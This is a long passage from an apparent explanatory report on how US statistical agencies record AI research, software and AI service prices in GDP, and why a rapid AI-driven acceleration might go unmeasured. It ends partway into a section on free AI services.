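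Comparing GDP with GDI cannot reveal errors in prices, because BEA uses the GDP deflator to convert GDI into real terms. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the higher investment in that quarter mainly to software, whose prices BLS had revised. Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft überrascht* (2026) reports that the same revision lowered the GDP deflator's growth from 2.3 to 1.9 percent. Lower prices therefore account for nearly half of the 0.9 point added to real GDP growth. If the new deflator is wrong, real GDP and real GDI are both wrong, so their close agreement in the third quarter is not evidence that the deflator is right.

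### What a revision could create or erase

Fixler and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that revisions follow a normal distribution, so their figures can be used to roughly estimate the odds of a revision of a given size. For quarterly real GDP growth, revisions from the advance to the latest estimate have a standard deviation of 1.56 points. For annual growth, an average revision of 0.37 point implies a standard deviation of about 0.46 point.

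| Real GDP growth | One quarter, at an annual rate | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Average revision, in either direction | 1.2 points | 0.4 point |
| Range containing 90 percent of revisions | −2.6 to +2.6 points | −0.8 to +0.8 point |
| Chance of losing at least one point | About 26 percent | Less than 2 percent |
| Chance of gaining at least one point | About 26 percent | Less than 2 percent |

An average revision could therefore create or erase an apparent acceleration of about 1.2 points in one quarter or 0.4 point in one year. Revisions to productivity are probably somewhat larger, because productivity figures also contain errors in hours worked and cover a smaller part of the economy. If the higher estimate of the average annual revision, 0.7 point, is right, the chance that revision lowers a year's growth by a full point rises to about 13 percent.

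Ordinary revisions would be too small to hide explosive growth. If growth ran at 19 percent for a full quarter, it would be 16.5 points above a normal rate of 2.5 percent, a gap more than ten times the standard deviation of past revisions. Revisions might be larger than usual in such an economy, because BEA would be extrapolating from a past unlike the present, but they would need to be far larger to make growth look normal.

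A moderate acceleration that began on January 1, 2027, would add half a percentage point to growth in 2027 and a full point in 2028. A later revision would have about a 14 percent chance of erasing the extra growth from the 2027 figure, but less than a 2 percent chance of erasing it from the 2028 figure.

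## How research inside AI companies is recorded

BEA values research that a company does for its own use at what it cost, because the company does not sell the results and they have no market price. Revisions bring BEA's estimate closer to that cost. If an AI company made ten times as many discoveries on the same budget, better data on its spending would not make its recorded research any larger.

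### One AI company's spending

Suppose an American AI company spends $1 billion on research in a year. It pays its researchers $300 million and rents $400 million of computing from a cloud provider. Its own servers lose $200 million in value while they run experiments, and electricity, offices and other costs come to $100 million. The company also buys $500 million of new servers and sells $800 million of access to its models.

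*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), written by three BEA economists, explains how BEA records AI software, research and services. It does not discuss rented computing or training runs (the long computations that turn data into a working model), but BEA's general rules imply the following treatment.

| Item | Amount | How BEA records it | Direct addition to GDP |
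|---|---|---|---|
| New servers, made in the United States | $500 million | Equipment investment | $500 million |
| Research, including training runs | $1,000 million | Own-account investment | $1,000 million |
| Access sold to American households | $200 million | Consumer spending | $200 million |
| Access sold to customers abroad | $100 million | Exports | $100 million |
| Access sold to American businesses | $500 million | Intermediate input | None |

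The rented computing is an intermediate input, so BEA subtracts it from the company's output. But that output also includes the research, which BEA values at its full cost, including the rent. The $400 million is therefore counted in GDP once, as part of research investment. If the company had rented the same computers to answer customers' questions, the rent would have been an ordinary cost of the service, counted in GDP only through the price that final customers paid.

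Servers that the company owns enter GDP at two different times. BEA counts the purchase as equipment investment in the year it happens. In later years, the servers' loss of value, or depreciation, counts as part of the cost of the research they are used for, and so as part of research investment. BEA subtracts depreciation when it calculates net domestic product but not when it calculates GDP, which is why GDP is called "gross".

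A failed training run adds as much to investment as a successful one. Moylan and Okubo (2020), in *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts*, explain that BEA included unsuccessful projects in its first research account because it assumed that the returns from successful projects pay for the failures. BEA treats oil and mineral exploration the same way.

BEA records a model at what its training run cost, even if the model is worth far more, and then depreciates it. *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives annual depreciation rates of 16 percent for research companies, 22 percent for software publishers and 36 percent for companies that design computer systems. At 36 percent, research that cost $1 billion would count as $640 million of capital after a year and about $410 million after two. BEA estimated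 these rates from data for 1987 to 2007, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an AI model becomes obsolete.

### BEA's three examples

Highfill and colleagues work through three small transactions that involve AI.

| What happens | What BEA records | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A telecommunications company pays a software designer $100 for an AI customer-service program | $100 of software investment | $100 |
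| The telecommunications company develops the program itself | $50 of own-account research and $50 of own-account software | $100 |
| A software designer pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months, then sells a program for $100 | $25 of intermediate inputs and $100 of software investment | $100 |

In the first example, the designer buys $20 of electricity, rent and other inputs. Its own value added is $80, and its suppliers account for the other $20.

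In the second example, the telecommunications company uses its existing staff and buys nothing extra, so no sale takes place. BEA adds a $100 asset to the company's output. Because the company's costs have not changed, its operating surplus, the income left after wages and inputs, rises by the full $100. This example is the closest to an AI company developing a model for its own use.

In the third, the AI provider's value added is $25 and the designer's is $75. Highfill and colleagues warn against treating $25 as the value of the AI, since the code generator probably also made the designer more productive. That gain would raise the designer's surplus, but BEA could not separate it from the rest of that surplus. If the designer had paid $25 for several years' use, BEA would count the payment as an investment under its one-year rule, and the two purchases would add $125 to GDP.

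The first two examples produce the same GDP only if the program's price equals the cost of writing it. Suppose AI tools reduce that cost from $100 to $10. A software designer with few competitors might still charge $100, and BEA would still record $100 of investment. If the telecommunications company wrote the program itself, BEA would record $10.

### Where research on software goes

An AI company does both research and software development, and BEA has a separate investment line for each. In 2014, BEA removed research on software from the research line and kept it in the software line to avoid double counting. Crawford and colleagues put business research in 2012 at $241 billion excluding research on software and $303 billion including it.

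BEA appears to have moved most of this spending since then. Moylan and Okubo give $292 billion for business research in 2012, much closer to the total that includes software. Their 2007 figure, $255 billion, is also close to the earlier total with software ($258 billion) and far from the total without it ($211 billion). Other revisions could explain part of the change. In the second of BEA's three examples, developing the AI counts as research and building a program around it counts as software.

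Moving spending between the two lines hardly changes GDP, since both are investment. In the detailed tables, however, a jump in one line may reflect a change of classification rather than an AI acceleration, so the total for the two lines is safer to follow.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that surveys research spending, assigns all of a company's research to the company's main industry. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reassigns the research to the industry of the establishment that did it. If a search company owns a separate AI laboratory, BEA would record the laboratory as producing research services and the search company's industry as investing in them. The current industry classification lists AI research under the physical, engineering and life sciences, so BEA would combine the laboratory's output with that of companies studying materials or diseases.

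### Why BEA values research at cost

BEA uses market prices where it can, so it values research that one organization sells to another at the sale price, which includes the seller's profit. Research that an organization does for itself, called own-account research, has no sale price, so BEA adds up wages, materials, depreciation and other costs, and includes no profit. Research that cost $1 billion might therefore count as $1.1 billion if a contractor sold it and as $1 billion if a company did the same work for itself.

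In *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D*, Robbins, Belay and colleagues (2012) describe two obstacles to finding a price for research. Companies do most research for internal use, so there are few sales to observe. Each project also differs from the last, so statisticians can't track the price of a standard unit from year to year, as they can with a liter of milk.

Economists have tried several substitutes for a direct measure of research output. Patents can be counted, but many are almost worthless, a few are extremely valuable, and the best data on them arrive several years late. New drug approvals measure the output of pharmaceutical research more directly, though they do not show how much better each drug is. Profits from the resulting products also depend on marketing, competition and other factors. BEA once used the prices of products sold by research-intensive industries, which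 assumes that research is the main reason those prices change.

None of these would obviously work for AI. Companies publish benchmark scores and estimates of their own research speed, but BEA would have to decide what an improvement was worth in dollars before counting it in GDP.

### How BEA builds the deflator

With no output prices to use, BEA builds its deflator for research from the prices of what goes into it. The growth of an input-cost price index is approximately

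Input-cost growth = Σ (share of costᵢ × price growthᵢ)

where i runs over the inputs. BEA combines them with the Fisher formula, which gives nearly the same answer when prices and shares change slowly. For research companies in 2012, wages and salaries made up 61 percent of the index, materials and supplies 9 percent, depreciation 4 percent, and other costs, such as energy and purchased services, 26 percent. If wages rose by 5 percent and all other input prices by 2 percent, input costs would rise by about 3.8 percent.

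BEA gives these research-company costs a 60 percent weight in its business index. The other 40 percent comes from costs across all private industries, because many companies outside the research industry also do research. The price of computing therefore has only a small weight in the index, although AI companies spend heavily on computing.

An index of costs alone would assume that a researcher never becomes more productive. BEA therefore makes an adjustment:

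Growth of the research price index = input-cost growth − TFP growth in the private nonfarm business sector

In the example, if economy-wide TFP grew by 0.8 percent, the research price index would rise by 3.0 percent. Robbins and colleagues give an actual case from pharmaceutical research in 2003, when input costs rose by 2.0 percent and TFP by 2.4 percent, so the index fell by 0.4 percent.

The second term measures the productivity of the whole economy, including warehouses and restaurants. BEA uses it because it has no good measure of researchers' productivity. Robbins and colleagues considered using the productivity of a similar industry, such as engineering or software publishing, but the trends in those industries differed so much that the choice would have had a large and potentially arbitrary effect.

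Estimates differ on whether researchers' productivity is rising or falling. Robbins and colleagues cite a British study by Carol Corrado, Peter Goodridge and Jonathan Haskel, which estimated that the price of research fell 7.5 percent a year over more than two decades, implying rapid productivity gains. They object that the study attributed too much of the economy's unexplained growth to research, including some that may have come from measurement errors. In American pharmaceutical research, by contrast, spending per new drug had been rising.

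Before AI, the choice of deflator made little difference to GDP. The table shows how three deflators would have changed average annual growth from 1998 to 2007.

| Deflator | Real business research | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Input costs only | 2.8 percent | 2.81 percent |
| Input costs with the productivity adjustment | 4.1 percent | 2.84 percent |
| Prices of products from research-intensive industries | 5.5 percent | 2.88 percent |

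Estimated research growth almost doubled from the first method to the last, but estimated GDP growth rose by only 0.07 percentage point. Because the choice of method had so little effect on GDP growth, BEA could reasonably choose a simple one.

When BEA added research to GDP in 2013, it deflated all business research with a single price index that combined input costs with a productivity adjustment. Robbins and colleagues wrote that BEA's index for custom and own-account software also combined the two. BEA therefore adjusts an AI company's in-house work for price changes in much the same way whether it records the work as research or as software. It uses other price indexes for the access that the company sells to customers.

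### Ten times as many results on the same budget

BEA's price index for research rose 4.1 percent, from 120.9 in the last quarter of 2024 to 125.8 in the last quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for research and development, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's copy of BEA's data. The figures date from March 2026, before BEA's annual update, and cover all research counted in GDP, including the government's.

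Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion in each of those quarters. It produces 100 results in the first quarter and, with the help of AI, 1,000 equally valuable results in the second.

| | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Results | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost per result | $10 million | $1 million |
| BEA's price index | 120.9 | 125.8 |
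| Recorded real investment, in 2024 prices | $1,000 million | $960 million |
| Real investment valued by results | $1,000 million | $10,000 million |

Recorded real investment is $1,000 million × 120.9 / 125.8, or about $960 million, a fall of 4 percent even though research output has risen tenfold.

The fall would be larger if the laboratory used AI to save money. Replacing $300 million of researchers' pay with $30 million of computing would reduce its costs to $730 million. Recorded real investment would be about $700 million, 30 percent below the 2024 figure, however many results the AI produced. If the laboratory doubled its budget instead, recorded real investment would rise by about 92 percent, even if it discovered nothing.

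Pay increases can distort the figures in the other direction. If one AI company doubled its researchers' salaries to keep them, its recorded investment would rise sharply even if they did the same work. The price index would remove little of that increase because it follows average pay across the research industry and the whole private sector.

If only research accelerates, the choice of deflator could greatly affect measured GDP growth. Suppose AI companies spend 0.2 percent of GDP on research and their research output rises tenfold without any extra spending. Valued at the old prices, the additional research would increase real GDP by 1.8 percent. Valued at the new prices, which are 90 percent lower, it would increase real GDP by about 0.2 percent. The Fisher average of the two is roughly 1 percent, which is as much as a moderate economy-wide acceleration adds in one year. Under BEA's present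 method, the same tenfold rise would lower GDP growth by less than 0.01 percentage point.

That calculation favors the results-based measure, because the thousandth result may be worth much less than the first and the company may not be able to use them all. An accurate deflator would have to allow for this and would probably show a smaller increase, but it would not show a decrease.

BEA's productivity adjustment would respond only after the rest of the economy had changed. If AI added a percentage point to economy-wide TFP growth, BEA would lower the growth of the research price index by a percentage point, which would raise recorded real research growth by the same amount. The adjustment would apply to all business research, including fields that AI had not affected.

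BEA can record the effects of the missing research output later, once better models lead to products that people buy or help other companies produce more. BLS would attribute part of that growth to TFP because it would have counted too little research capital. An acceleration inside AI laboratories could therefore first appear as unexplained productivity growth in other industries, years after it began.

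Recent figures show no sign of an AI takeoff. In 2024, real private investment grew by 1.4 percent in research and 5.4 percent in own-account software, according to a copy of BEA's table at DBnomics, a site that republishes official statistics. These rates show that companies increased their inputs modestly, but they contain almost no information about what each researcher achieved.

### The research surveys and the quarterly estimates

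Even research spending takes a long time to appear in the national accounts. BEA estimates it mainly from NSF surveys, most of which are annual. *Business R&D Performed in the United States Reached $356 Billion in 2015* (Wolfe 2017) published the business total for 2015 in August 2017, about 20 months after the year ended.

Until these surveys arrive, BEA estimates research from other data. The table applies the methods in Crawford and colleagues' article to the first quarter of 2027. The last date assumes that NSF takes as long as it did for 2015.

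| Estimate | Date | Basis for business research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | April 29, 2027 | Total wages in all private industries |
| Second | May 27, 2027 | Research expenses in listed companies' quarterly reports |
| Third | June 25, 2027 | The same reports |
| Annual update with survey data | About September 2029 | NSF survey of businesses |

For the advance estimate, BEA increases the previous quarter's research spending by the percentage that private wages grew. If wages rose by 1 percent, recorded spending would too, even if every AI company had doubled its budget.

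The first estimate of real research investment contains less information still, because BEA also extends the price index with wage data. Total wages are roughly the number of workers times average pay, so dividing them by an index of average pay leaves little more than the number of workers. Until BEA has the company reports, its figure for real research largely follows private employment, apart from differences in weights and smoothing.

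The second estimate is better because it uses the research spending that companies report. BEA compares the same publicly traded companies in both quarters, so a privately owned AI laboratory would be left out. A large listed company that funded AI research could be included, but its AI spending would be combined with its other research spending.

After the annual survey arrives, BEA again uses listed companies' reports to divide the survey's total for the year among the quarters. If a private laboratory tripled its spending in July, the survey could eventually capture the increase, but BEA might still put part of it in the wrong quarter.

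BEA extends the figures for universities and other nonprofit institutions using wages in education and health care, and those for the federal government using budget documents. It later spreads the annual totals for these organizations across the year without assuming any quarterly pattern, so the figures could never be used to reliably identify the quarter in which academic AI research began to accelerate.

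The surveys do not consistently separate AI research from other research. NSF first asked businesses about AI research for 2019, when 2,590 companies reported some spending on it. Highfill and colleagues write that the questions have not appeared consistently since. A long series would have let economists at least compare AI companies' spending with other companies'.

### Government and military research

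Military work raises the same problem, because BEA values most government output, including defense, at cost. BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) treats government as both a producer of services and the consumer or investor that uses them.

Suppose an AI system lets analysts at a military intelligence office study ten times as many satellite images. If the office's costs stay the same, its recorded output stays the same. If it then replaces half the analysts with a cheaper AI service, its recorded output falls. A government could make a decisive advance in military AI, and GDP would show only what it spent.

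Military research is large enough for this to matter. Moylan and Okubo put federal investment in research at $129 billion in 2017, including $55 billion for defense. BEA treats whoever pays for research as its owner, so the total includes work the government paid private companies to do. In 2012 the federal government funded $137 billion of research. Its own employees did $36 billion of it, private businesses did $46 billion, and universities and nonprofits did most of the rest.

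When a military agency hires an AI company to do research, BEA records the contract price as government investment. It adjusts this value for inflation with the business research price index, so real investment would not rise if the company delivered ten times as much research for the same fee. When federal researchers do the work themselves, BEA uses a separate index built from federal pay, purchased inputs and depreciation. It applies civilian prices even to defense research because it considers them a better match for what research requires.

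### How slowly definitions change

BEA could improve its treatment of AI, but the last comparable change took about two decades. BEA treated business research as an intermediate input until 2013, although the idea of counting it as investment was already old by then.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1968 | An international revision notes the need for guidelines on whether research is investment |
| 1993 | The System of National Accounts encourages experiments in satellite accounts |
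| 1994 | BEA publishes its first research satellite account |
| 2006 | BEA publishes a revised account, which it updates in 2007 and 2010 |
| 2008 | The System of National Accounts classifies research as investment |
| 2013 | BEA includes research investment in GDP |

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used the satellite account to test methods without changing the main figures. It had to decide who owned research, how fast research lost its value and which prices to use. BEA moved the results into GDP on July 31, 2013, 19 years after the first account and five years after the international standard changed.

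When BEA reclassified research as investment, it added businesses' research spending to output, which raised GDP. Government and nonprofit research was already in GDP as consumption, so reclassifying it raised GDP only by the depreciation on the new assets.

BEA also revised its earlier figures, as it had when it began counting software as investment. Its estimates of research investment now go back to 1929, although the NSF surveys begin in 1953. For the years before the surveys, BEA relied mainly on the number of scientists and engineers that businesses employed. A later change in how BEA treats AI could likewise reveal growth that the original figures missed, if suitable data from those years still exist.

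The AI account that BEA is exploring would be a satellite account, like those it publishes for outdoor recreation and the marine economy. Highfill and colleagues expect the main difficulties to be defining AI production and separating it from other activity in the same categories. They discuss purchased private data, chip companies' financial reports and counts of workers in AI-related occupations, and find significant weaknesses in every source. Developing a new satellite account often takes years, and new survey questions would take many years to produce usable figures.

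The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new international standard, the 2025 System of National Accounts, in March 2025. It treats AI as a type of computer software that countries should show separately, and it recognizes data as a produced asset when an organization uses the data in production for more than a year. An AI company's spending on collecting and organizing training data could then count as investment even where it is now an ordinary expense. BEA has published experimental estimates of the value of data.

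The new categories should make spending on AI easier to find, but countries would still value most own-account software and data at cost, so a laboratory that produced ten times as much on the same budget would show no gain in measured productivity. Many countries aim to adopt the standard around 2029 or 2030. BEA follows the international guidelines "to the extent feasible". If it took as long as it did to include research after the 2008 revision, the new treatment would enter American GDP in 2030.

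## How the prices of digital and AI services are measured

The access that AI companies sell has a market price, unlike the research they do for their own use. If a company charges $20 a month for an AI model and improves the model every few weeks, the subscription price stays constant while the price of a given amount of useful work falls. Measured output depends on which of these prices the price index tracks.

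### Matched models, hedonic adjustment and new goods

BLS normally uses the matched-model method. It chooses a specific product, records its price every month, and substitutes another only when the original is no longer on sale.

*Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) explains how this method can capture better quality indirectly. Suppose a program sells for $100, and its developer releases a second version at the same price that buyers consider 25 percent better. Few people will now pay $100 for the first version, so shops cut its price to $80. BLS is still tracking the first version, so it records a 20 percent fall in price, which fully accounts for the improvement.

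This mechanism doesn't work for online subscriptions. The developer replaces the old version on everyone's computer overnight, so no shop sells it at a discount. If the subscription stays at $20, the index doesn't move. If the developer adds an AI assistant and raises the price to $24, the index rises by 20 percent, even if customers think the assistant is worth far more than $4.

Hedonic adjustment deals with quality directly, by pricing a product according to its characteristics. Statisticians collect the prices and features of many models and estimate an equation such as

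ln(price) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + dₜ

where each x is a characteristic, such as memory or processor speed, each b shows how much buyers pay for it, and dₜ is the price level in period t for a product whose characteristics stay the same. Suppose a $1,000 laptop disappears from the shops and BLS replaces it with a $1,100 model. If the equation values the new model's extra features at $200, the comparable price is $900, a fall of 10 percent.

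BLS has used such equations for some high-technology products when it replaces one item with another. The economics blog Conversable Economist notes that the consumer price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. That was the drop in the price of a computer as good as the 2005 model, which few shoppers still wanted, so the amount they actually paid for a computer did not fall as much.

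Neither method fully covers a new good. Suppose a human translator charges $500 for a contract and an AI service starts doing the same job for $5. BLS eventually adds the AI service to its sample, and a year later the price is $4. The index then includes the fall from $5 to $4 but leaves out the fall from $500 to $5. BLS was slow to include mobile phones, and the economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1999 that the delay made the consumer price index for telecommunications rise about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast.

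### The US indexes for software, cloud computing and AI

The United States has no official price index for AI. BEA includes AI products in broader categories and uses the price indexes for those categories.

| Purchase | Price index | Adjustment for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Software for households | Consumer price index for software and accessories, until BEA changed its method in September 2026 | None in the consumer price index |
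| Ready-made software for businesses | Producer price index for software publishing, except games | Made by BEA |
| Custom and in-house software | Input costs and economy-wide productivity | Indirect |
| Cloud computing | Producer price indexes and data from 451 Research, a private company | Included in the private data |
| AI subscriptions and access fees | No separate index | Depends on the broader category |

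The entries for business software and cloud computing come from Highfill and colleagues. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak wrote in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (April 2026) that BEA would probably need private data to estimate AI price trends until government agencies collected their own. In another BEA paper from the same month, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels called it "crucial" to develop constant-quality price indexes for AI spending.

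The existing software price indexes have risen little. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*, the index for software other than games rose from 100 in June 2006 to 111.6 in April 2026, or about half a percent a year, before any adjustment by BEA.

That index fell by 3.3 percent in January 2026, while application software prices rose by 9.5 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity*. The two series cover many of the same kinds of products, so the choice of index can matter a lot over shorter periods.

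The price index for household software fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year for 25 years, then rose by about 20 percent between November 2025 and March 2026, an annual rate of 73 percent. Barbarino and colleagues found two likely sources of error in the index besides the missing quality adjustment.

One was what the index covered. BLS's category includes flash drives and blank discs, and the price of popular flash drives had risen by about 70 percent since November as data centers bought up memory chips. BEA used the BLS index for its own category, which contains neither. Software and accessories made up 0.035 percent of the consumer price index excluding food and energy, but 1.2 percent of BEA's equivalent. The shares differ because BLS asks households what they spend, while BEA starts from what businesses report selling to them.

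The way companies charge for AI can also distort measured prices. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 100 questions, then pays $30 and asks 300. The price per question has fallen from 20 cents to 10, but an index of subscription prices rises by 50 percent, partly because the subscriber is using more AI.

To estimate how much quality might matter, Barbarino and colleagues collected 117 comparisons of successive AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Scores improved by an average of 39.4 percent over the four months. They then assumed that consumer software improved by a quarter as much, which is 9.85 percent, or 32.6 percent at an annual rate. They estimated that software prices alone had risen at an annual rate of 74.3 percent. Dividing 1.743 by 1.326 gives a quality-adjusted increase of 31 percent. If software improved by half as much as the benchmark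 scores, the increase falls to about 2 percent. The result depends almost entirely on this fraction, which nobody has measured.

Their correction for flash drives is less convincing. They subtract the contribution of drives and discs and get a 52 percent increase for the category, but this treats the prices of drives and discs as if they had stayed constant. By their own figure, an index of software alone would have risen 74 percent, so removing the drives should have made almost no difference.

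Household software is about 0.7 percent of GDP. If its prices actually rose 31 percent rather than 74 percent, annualized GDP growth over those months was about 0.2 percentage point higher than BEA's figures implied.

On September 30, 2026, BEA changed how it measures the prices of household software, legal services and investment advice. The software change and other revisions cut the increase in household software prices over the year to July from 21.2 to 12.3 percent, according to *Not Even the Massive Changes of Methodology Can Get PCE Inflation Back* (Richter 2026). For the same spending in dollars, the smaller increase makes the real quantity of software about 8 percent larger and real GDP about 0.06 percent larger. The lower figure is closer to the long-run trend, though this alone doesn't make it more accurate.

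### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for AI

The official indexes don't show how fast output would grow if statisticians adjusted fully for the quality of AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to estimate this for the United States in *Measuring the AI Economy*. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in his university role and as a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

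They begin by estimating how many hours each type of AI chip ran, based on data centers' electricity use and the chips' characteristics. Multiplying these hours by rental prices gives computing spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growth of about 144 percent a year. Physical computing capacity grew faster, by about 213 percent a year, because newer chips perform more computation per dollar.

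They assume that companies use half of this capacity for inference (running finished models for users) and half for training and research, because there is almost no data on the actual split.

For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. For each level of benchmark performance, Korinek and McKelvey record the lowest price of any model that reaches it, and they combine the monthly changes with a Fisher formula like BEA's. The price per token at fixed performance fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens after a year.

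More tokens don't necessarily mean more answers. Responses to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times longer each year, partly offsetting the lower price. The calculation for the price of a response is

(1 / 35) × 2.2 = 0.063

The price therefore fell by about 94 percent, and a dollar bought about 15.9 times as many responses. Spending in 2024 was 2.45 times its 2023 level, so the quantity of inference was about 39 times its 2023 level (2.45 × 15.9). That growth of about 3,800 percent is in line with the published figure.

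For training, they use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by about two-thirds a year.

| Annual growth | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145 percent | 142 percent |
| Physical computing capacity | 212 percent | 214 percent |
| Inference, adjusted for quality | 3,798 percent | 3,754 percent |
| Training, adjusted for quality | 782 percent | 788 percent |
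| Total AI production | 2,290 percent | 2,271 percent |

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, attributes this growth to more data centers, better chips and better algorithms, with algorithms contributing most.

The total is sensitive to how its two parts are combined. In 2024, inference grew to 39 times its earlier level and training to 8.8 times, and a simple average of the two gives the total of 23.9 times, or growth of 2,290 percent. The Fisher formula, with equal spending shares in both years, would have given about 18.5 times, or growth of 1,750 percent.

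The price data have weaknesses too. The response lengths come from AI models in general, while the price index follows the cheapest model at each level. If cheap models reach a given score by producing much longer answers, the adjustment for length is too small. If responses had grown fivefold a year, for example, the price would have fallen by 86 percent instead of 94 percent. The index also assumes that customers switch to the cheapest suitable model, and it does not cover those who keep paying for the best one.

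Finally, the calculation combines the cost of computing with the price of the service, which works only if AI companies' profit margins are stable. If a company halves its prices by accepting a loss, the index falls even though the company has not become more efficient. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that they have little information on margins.

The index includes a new level of performance only from the month after it first appears, so it leaves out any benefit from being able to buy a capability that no earlier model had. This omission makes the estimate more cautious and gives the index the same new-goods problem as the official indexes.

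### From benchmark scores to economic value

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvement passed directly into final output, it would have added 2 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They call this an upper bound.

A rough calculation starts with estimated revenue from AI services of $28 billion in 2023, about 0.1 percent of GDP. Raising the quantity of these services to 39 times its earlier level would add 3.8 percent to GDP at 2023 prices, but only about 0.2 percent at 2024 prices, which are 94 percent lower. The Fisher average of the two is 2 percent.

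The large gap between the two answers means the average is very sensitive to the method used. If statisticians updated the weights every quarter, using the same figures and assuming smooth growth, the addition for 2024 would be only about 0.6 point. When a price falls by 94 percent in a year, the averaging method can matter more than the data on most other parts of the economy.

Korinek and McKelvey have more basic reasons for not treating the upper bound as an estimate. Businesses use most AI services to make other things, and economists don't know how much more a business can produce when its AI improves. People also use powerful models for simple tasks that an older model could do equally well. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim the error is large enough today to materially change headline figures.

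Conversable Economist objects that quality adjustment describes what producers supply, while GDP also depends on what buyers think it is worth. Extra speed and power may add little value beyond a certain point. A model that answers a customer's question correctly in two seconds is hardly worth more if it can also solve a research problem in mathematics.

A better measure would be the price of a completed task, including the work that people still do. Suppose an insurer pays $2 in AI fees to process a claim and $18 for an employee to check the result. If the AI fee falls by 94 percent, the cost of the claim falls from $20 to $18.12, or 9 percent. A more reliable model that cut checking time in half would save $9 per claim, even if its price per token didn't fall. An index of token prices would not capture that saving, and an index based on benchmark scores would capture it only if the benchmark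 measured the kind of reliability that reduces checking time.

The size of the price fall has a large effect on measured output. With the spending growth of 2024, different assumptions would give these results for inference:

| Annual fall in the price of a useful result | Growth in real inference output |
|---|---|
| None | 145 percent |
| 50 percent | 390 percent |
| 80 percent | 1,125 percent |
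| 94 percent | About 3,800 percent |

Even in the lowest row, the sector is growing extremely fast. Korinek and McKelvey argue that this conclusion would still hold if they had overstated quality somewhat. The evidence supports that claim much better than it supports any particular figure above 2,000 percent.

### When price errors cancel and when they don't

An error in the price index for AI does not necessarily make GDP wrong, because GDP excludes intermediate inputs. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of services to a law firm, which sells $1,000 of legal work to households.

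The next year, the AI company halves its price and the law firm uses twice as much AI, so its bill is still $100. The law firm handles 10 percent more cases at the same price per case, so its sales rise to $1,100. The table shows real value added at first-year prices, first with an accurate AI price index and then with one that misses the price cut.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, accurate index | Year 2, flat index |
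|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Law firm | $900 | $900 | $1,000 |
| GDP | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,100 |

GDP grows by 10 percent with either index. The flat index understates the AI company's output by $100, but it understates the law firm's purchases by the same amount, so the two errors cancel. If neither company hires anyone, the accurate index shows that the AI company's productivity doubled and the law firm's stayed the same, while the flat index attributes the whole gain to the law firm.

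BEA and BLS face this problem when they calculate productivity by industry. Highfill and Samuels use an equation that links prices to TFP:

Output price growth = Σ(cost share × input price growth) − TFP growth

If AI services make up 2 percent of an industry's costs and their price index grows 50 percentage points too fast, the industry's measured TFP growth will be about one point too high. An industry that uses a lot of AI could then appear to be accelerating when the improvement happened at its supplier. BEA also assumes that every industry pays the same price for a given input, so the accounts would not show, for example, a large discount that AI companies offered only to hospitals.

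Highfill and Samuels also looked for signs that AI was lowering prices in the industries that use it. In 2022 and 2023, output prices rose by an average of 2.3 percent a year in the industries that used the most AI and by 5.6 percent in the others. After allowing for each industry's earlier pattern, they estimated a difference of about 2 percentage points a year. The evidence is weak because inflation was high and uneven in those years, and they don't claim that AI caused the difference.

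The errors do not cancel in sales to final buyers. If the AI company had sold its services to households, the flat index would have made real consumption, and therefore GDP, $100 too low. GDP would also be too low if a business bought AI software as an investment or if the services were sold abroad. The AI company in the earlier example sells $200 million of access to American households, $100 million to foreign customers and $500 million to American businesses for current use. If its true prices halve while its revenue and the official index stay the same, real GDP will be $300 million too low at the old prices. The error in the $500 million of sales to American businesses cancels.

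For a country that buys most of its AI from abroad, failing to measure falling AI prices would make growth look too strong. If the law firm is British and the AI company American, the flat index makes Britain's real imports $100 too low, so British GDP appears to be $1,000 when it should be $900. American GDP appears to be $100 when it should be $200, so the errors cancel in the two countries' combined GDP.

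The example assumed that BLS could observe the price of a case. If the law firm's price index instead tracked lawyers' hourly rates, and AI let each lawyer handle twice as many cases per hour at the same rate, neither the index nor measured output would change. Households would get twice as much legal work per dollar, but GDP would not reflect the gain. Improving the AI price index would not correct this error, because it comes from how prices are measured in the industries that use AI.

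### Free services

Some AI services have no price. Coyle and Poquiz cite May 2025 figures showing that OpenAI had about 15.5 million paying subscribers and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 96 percent of users paid nothing.

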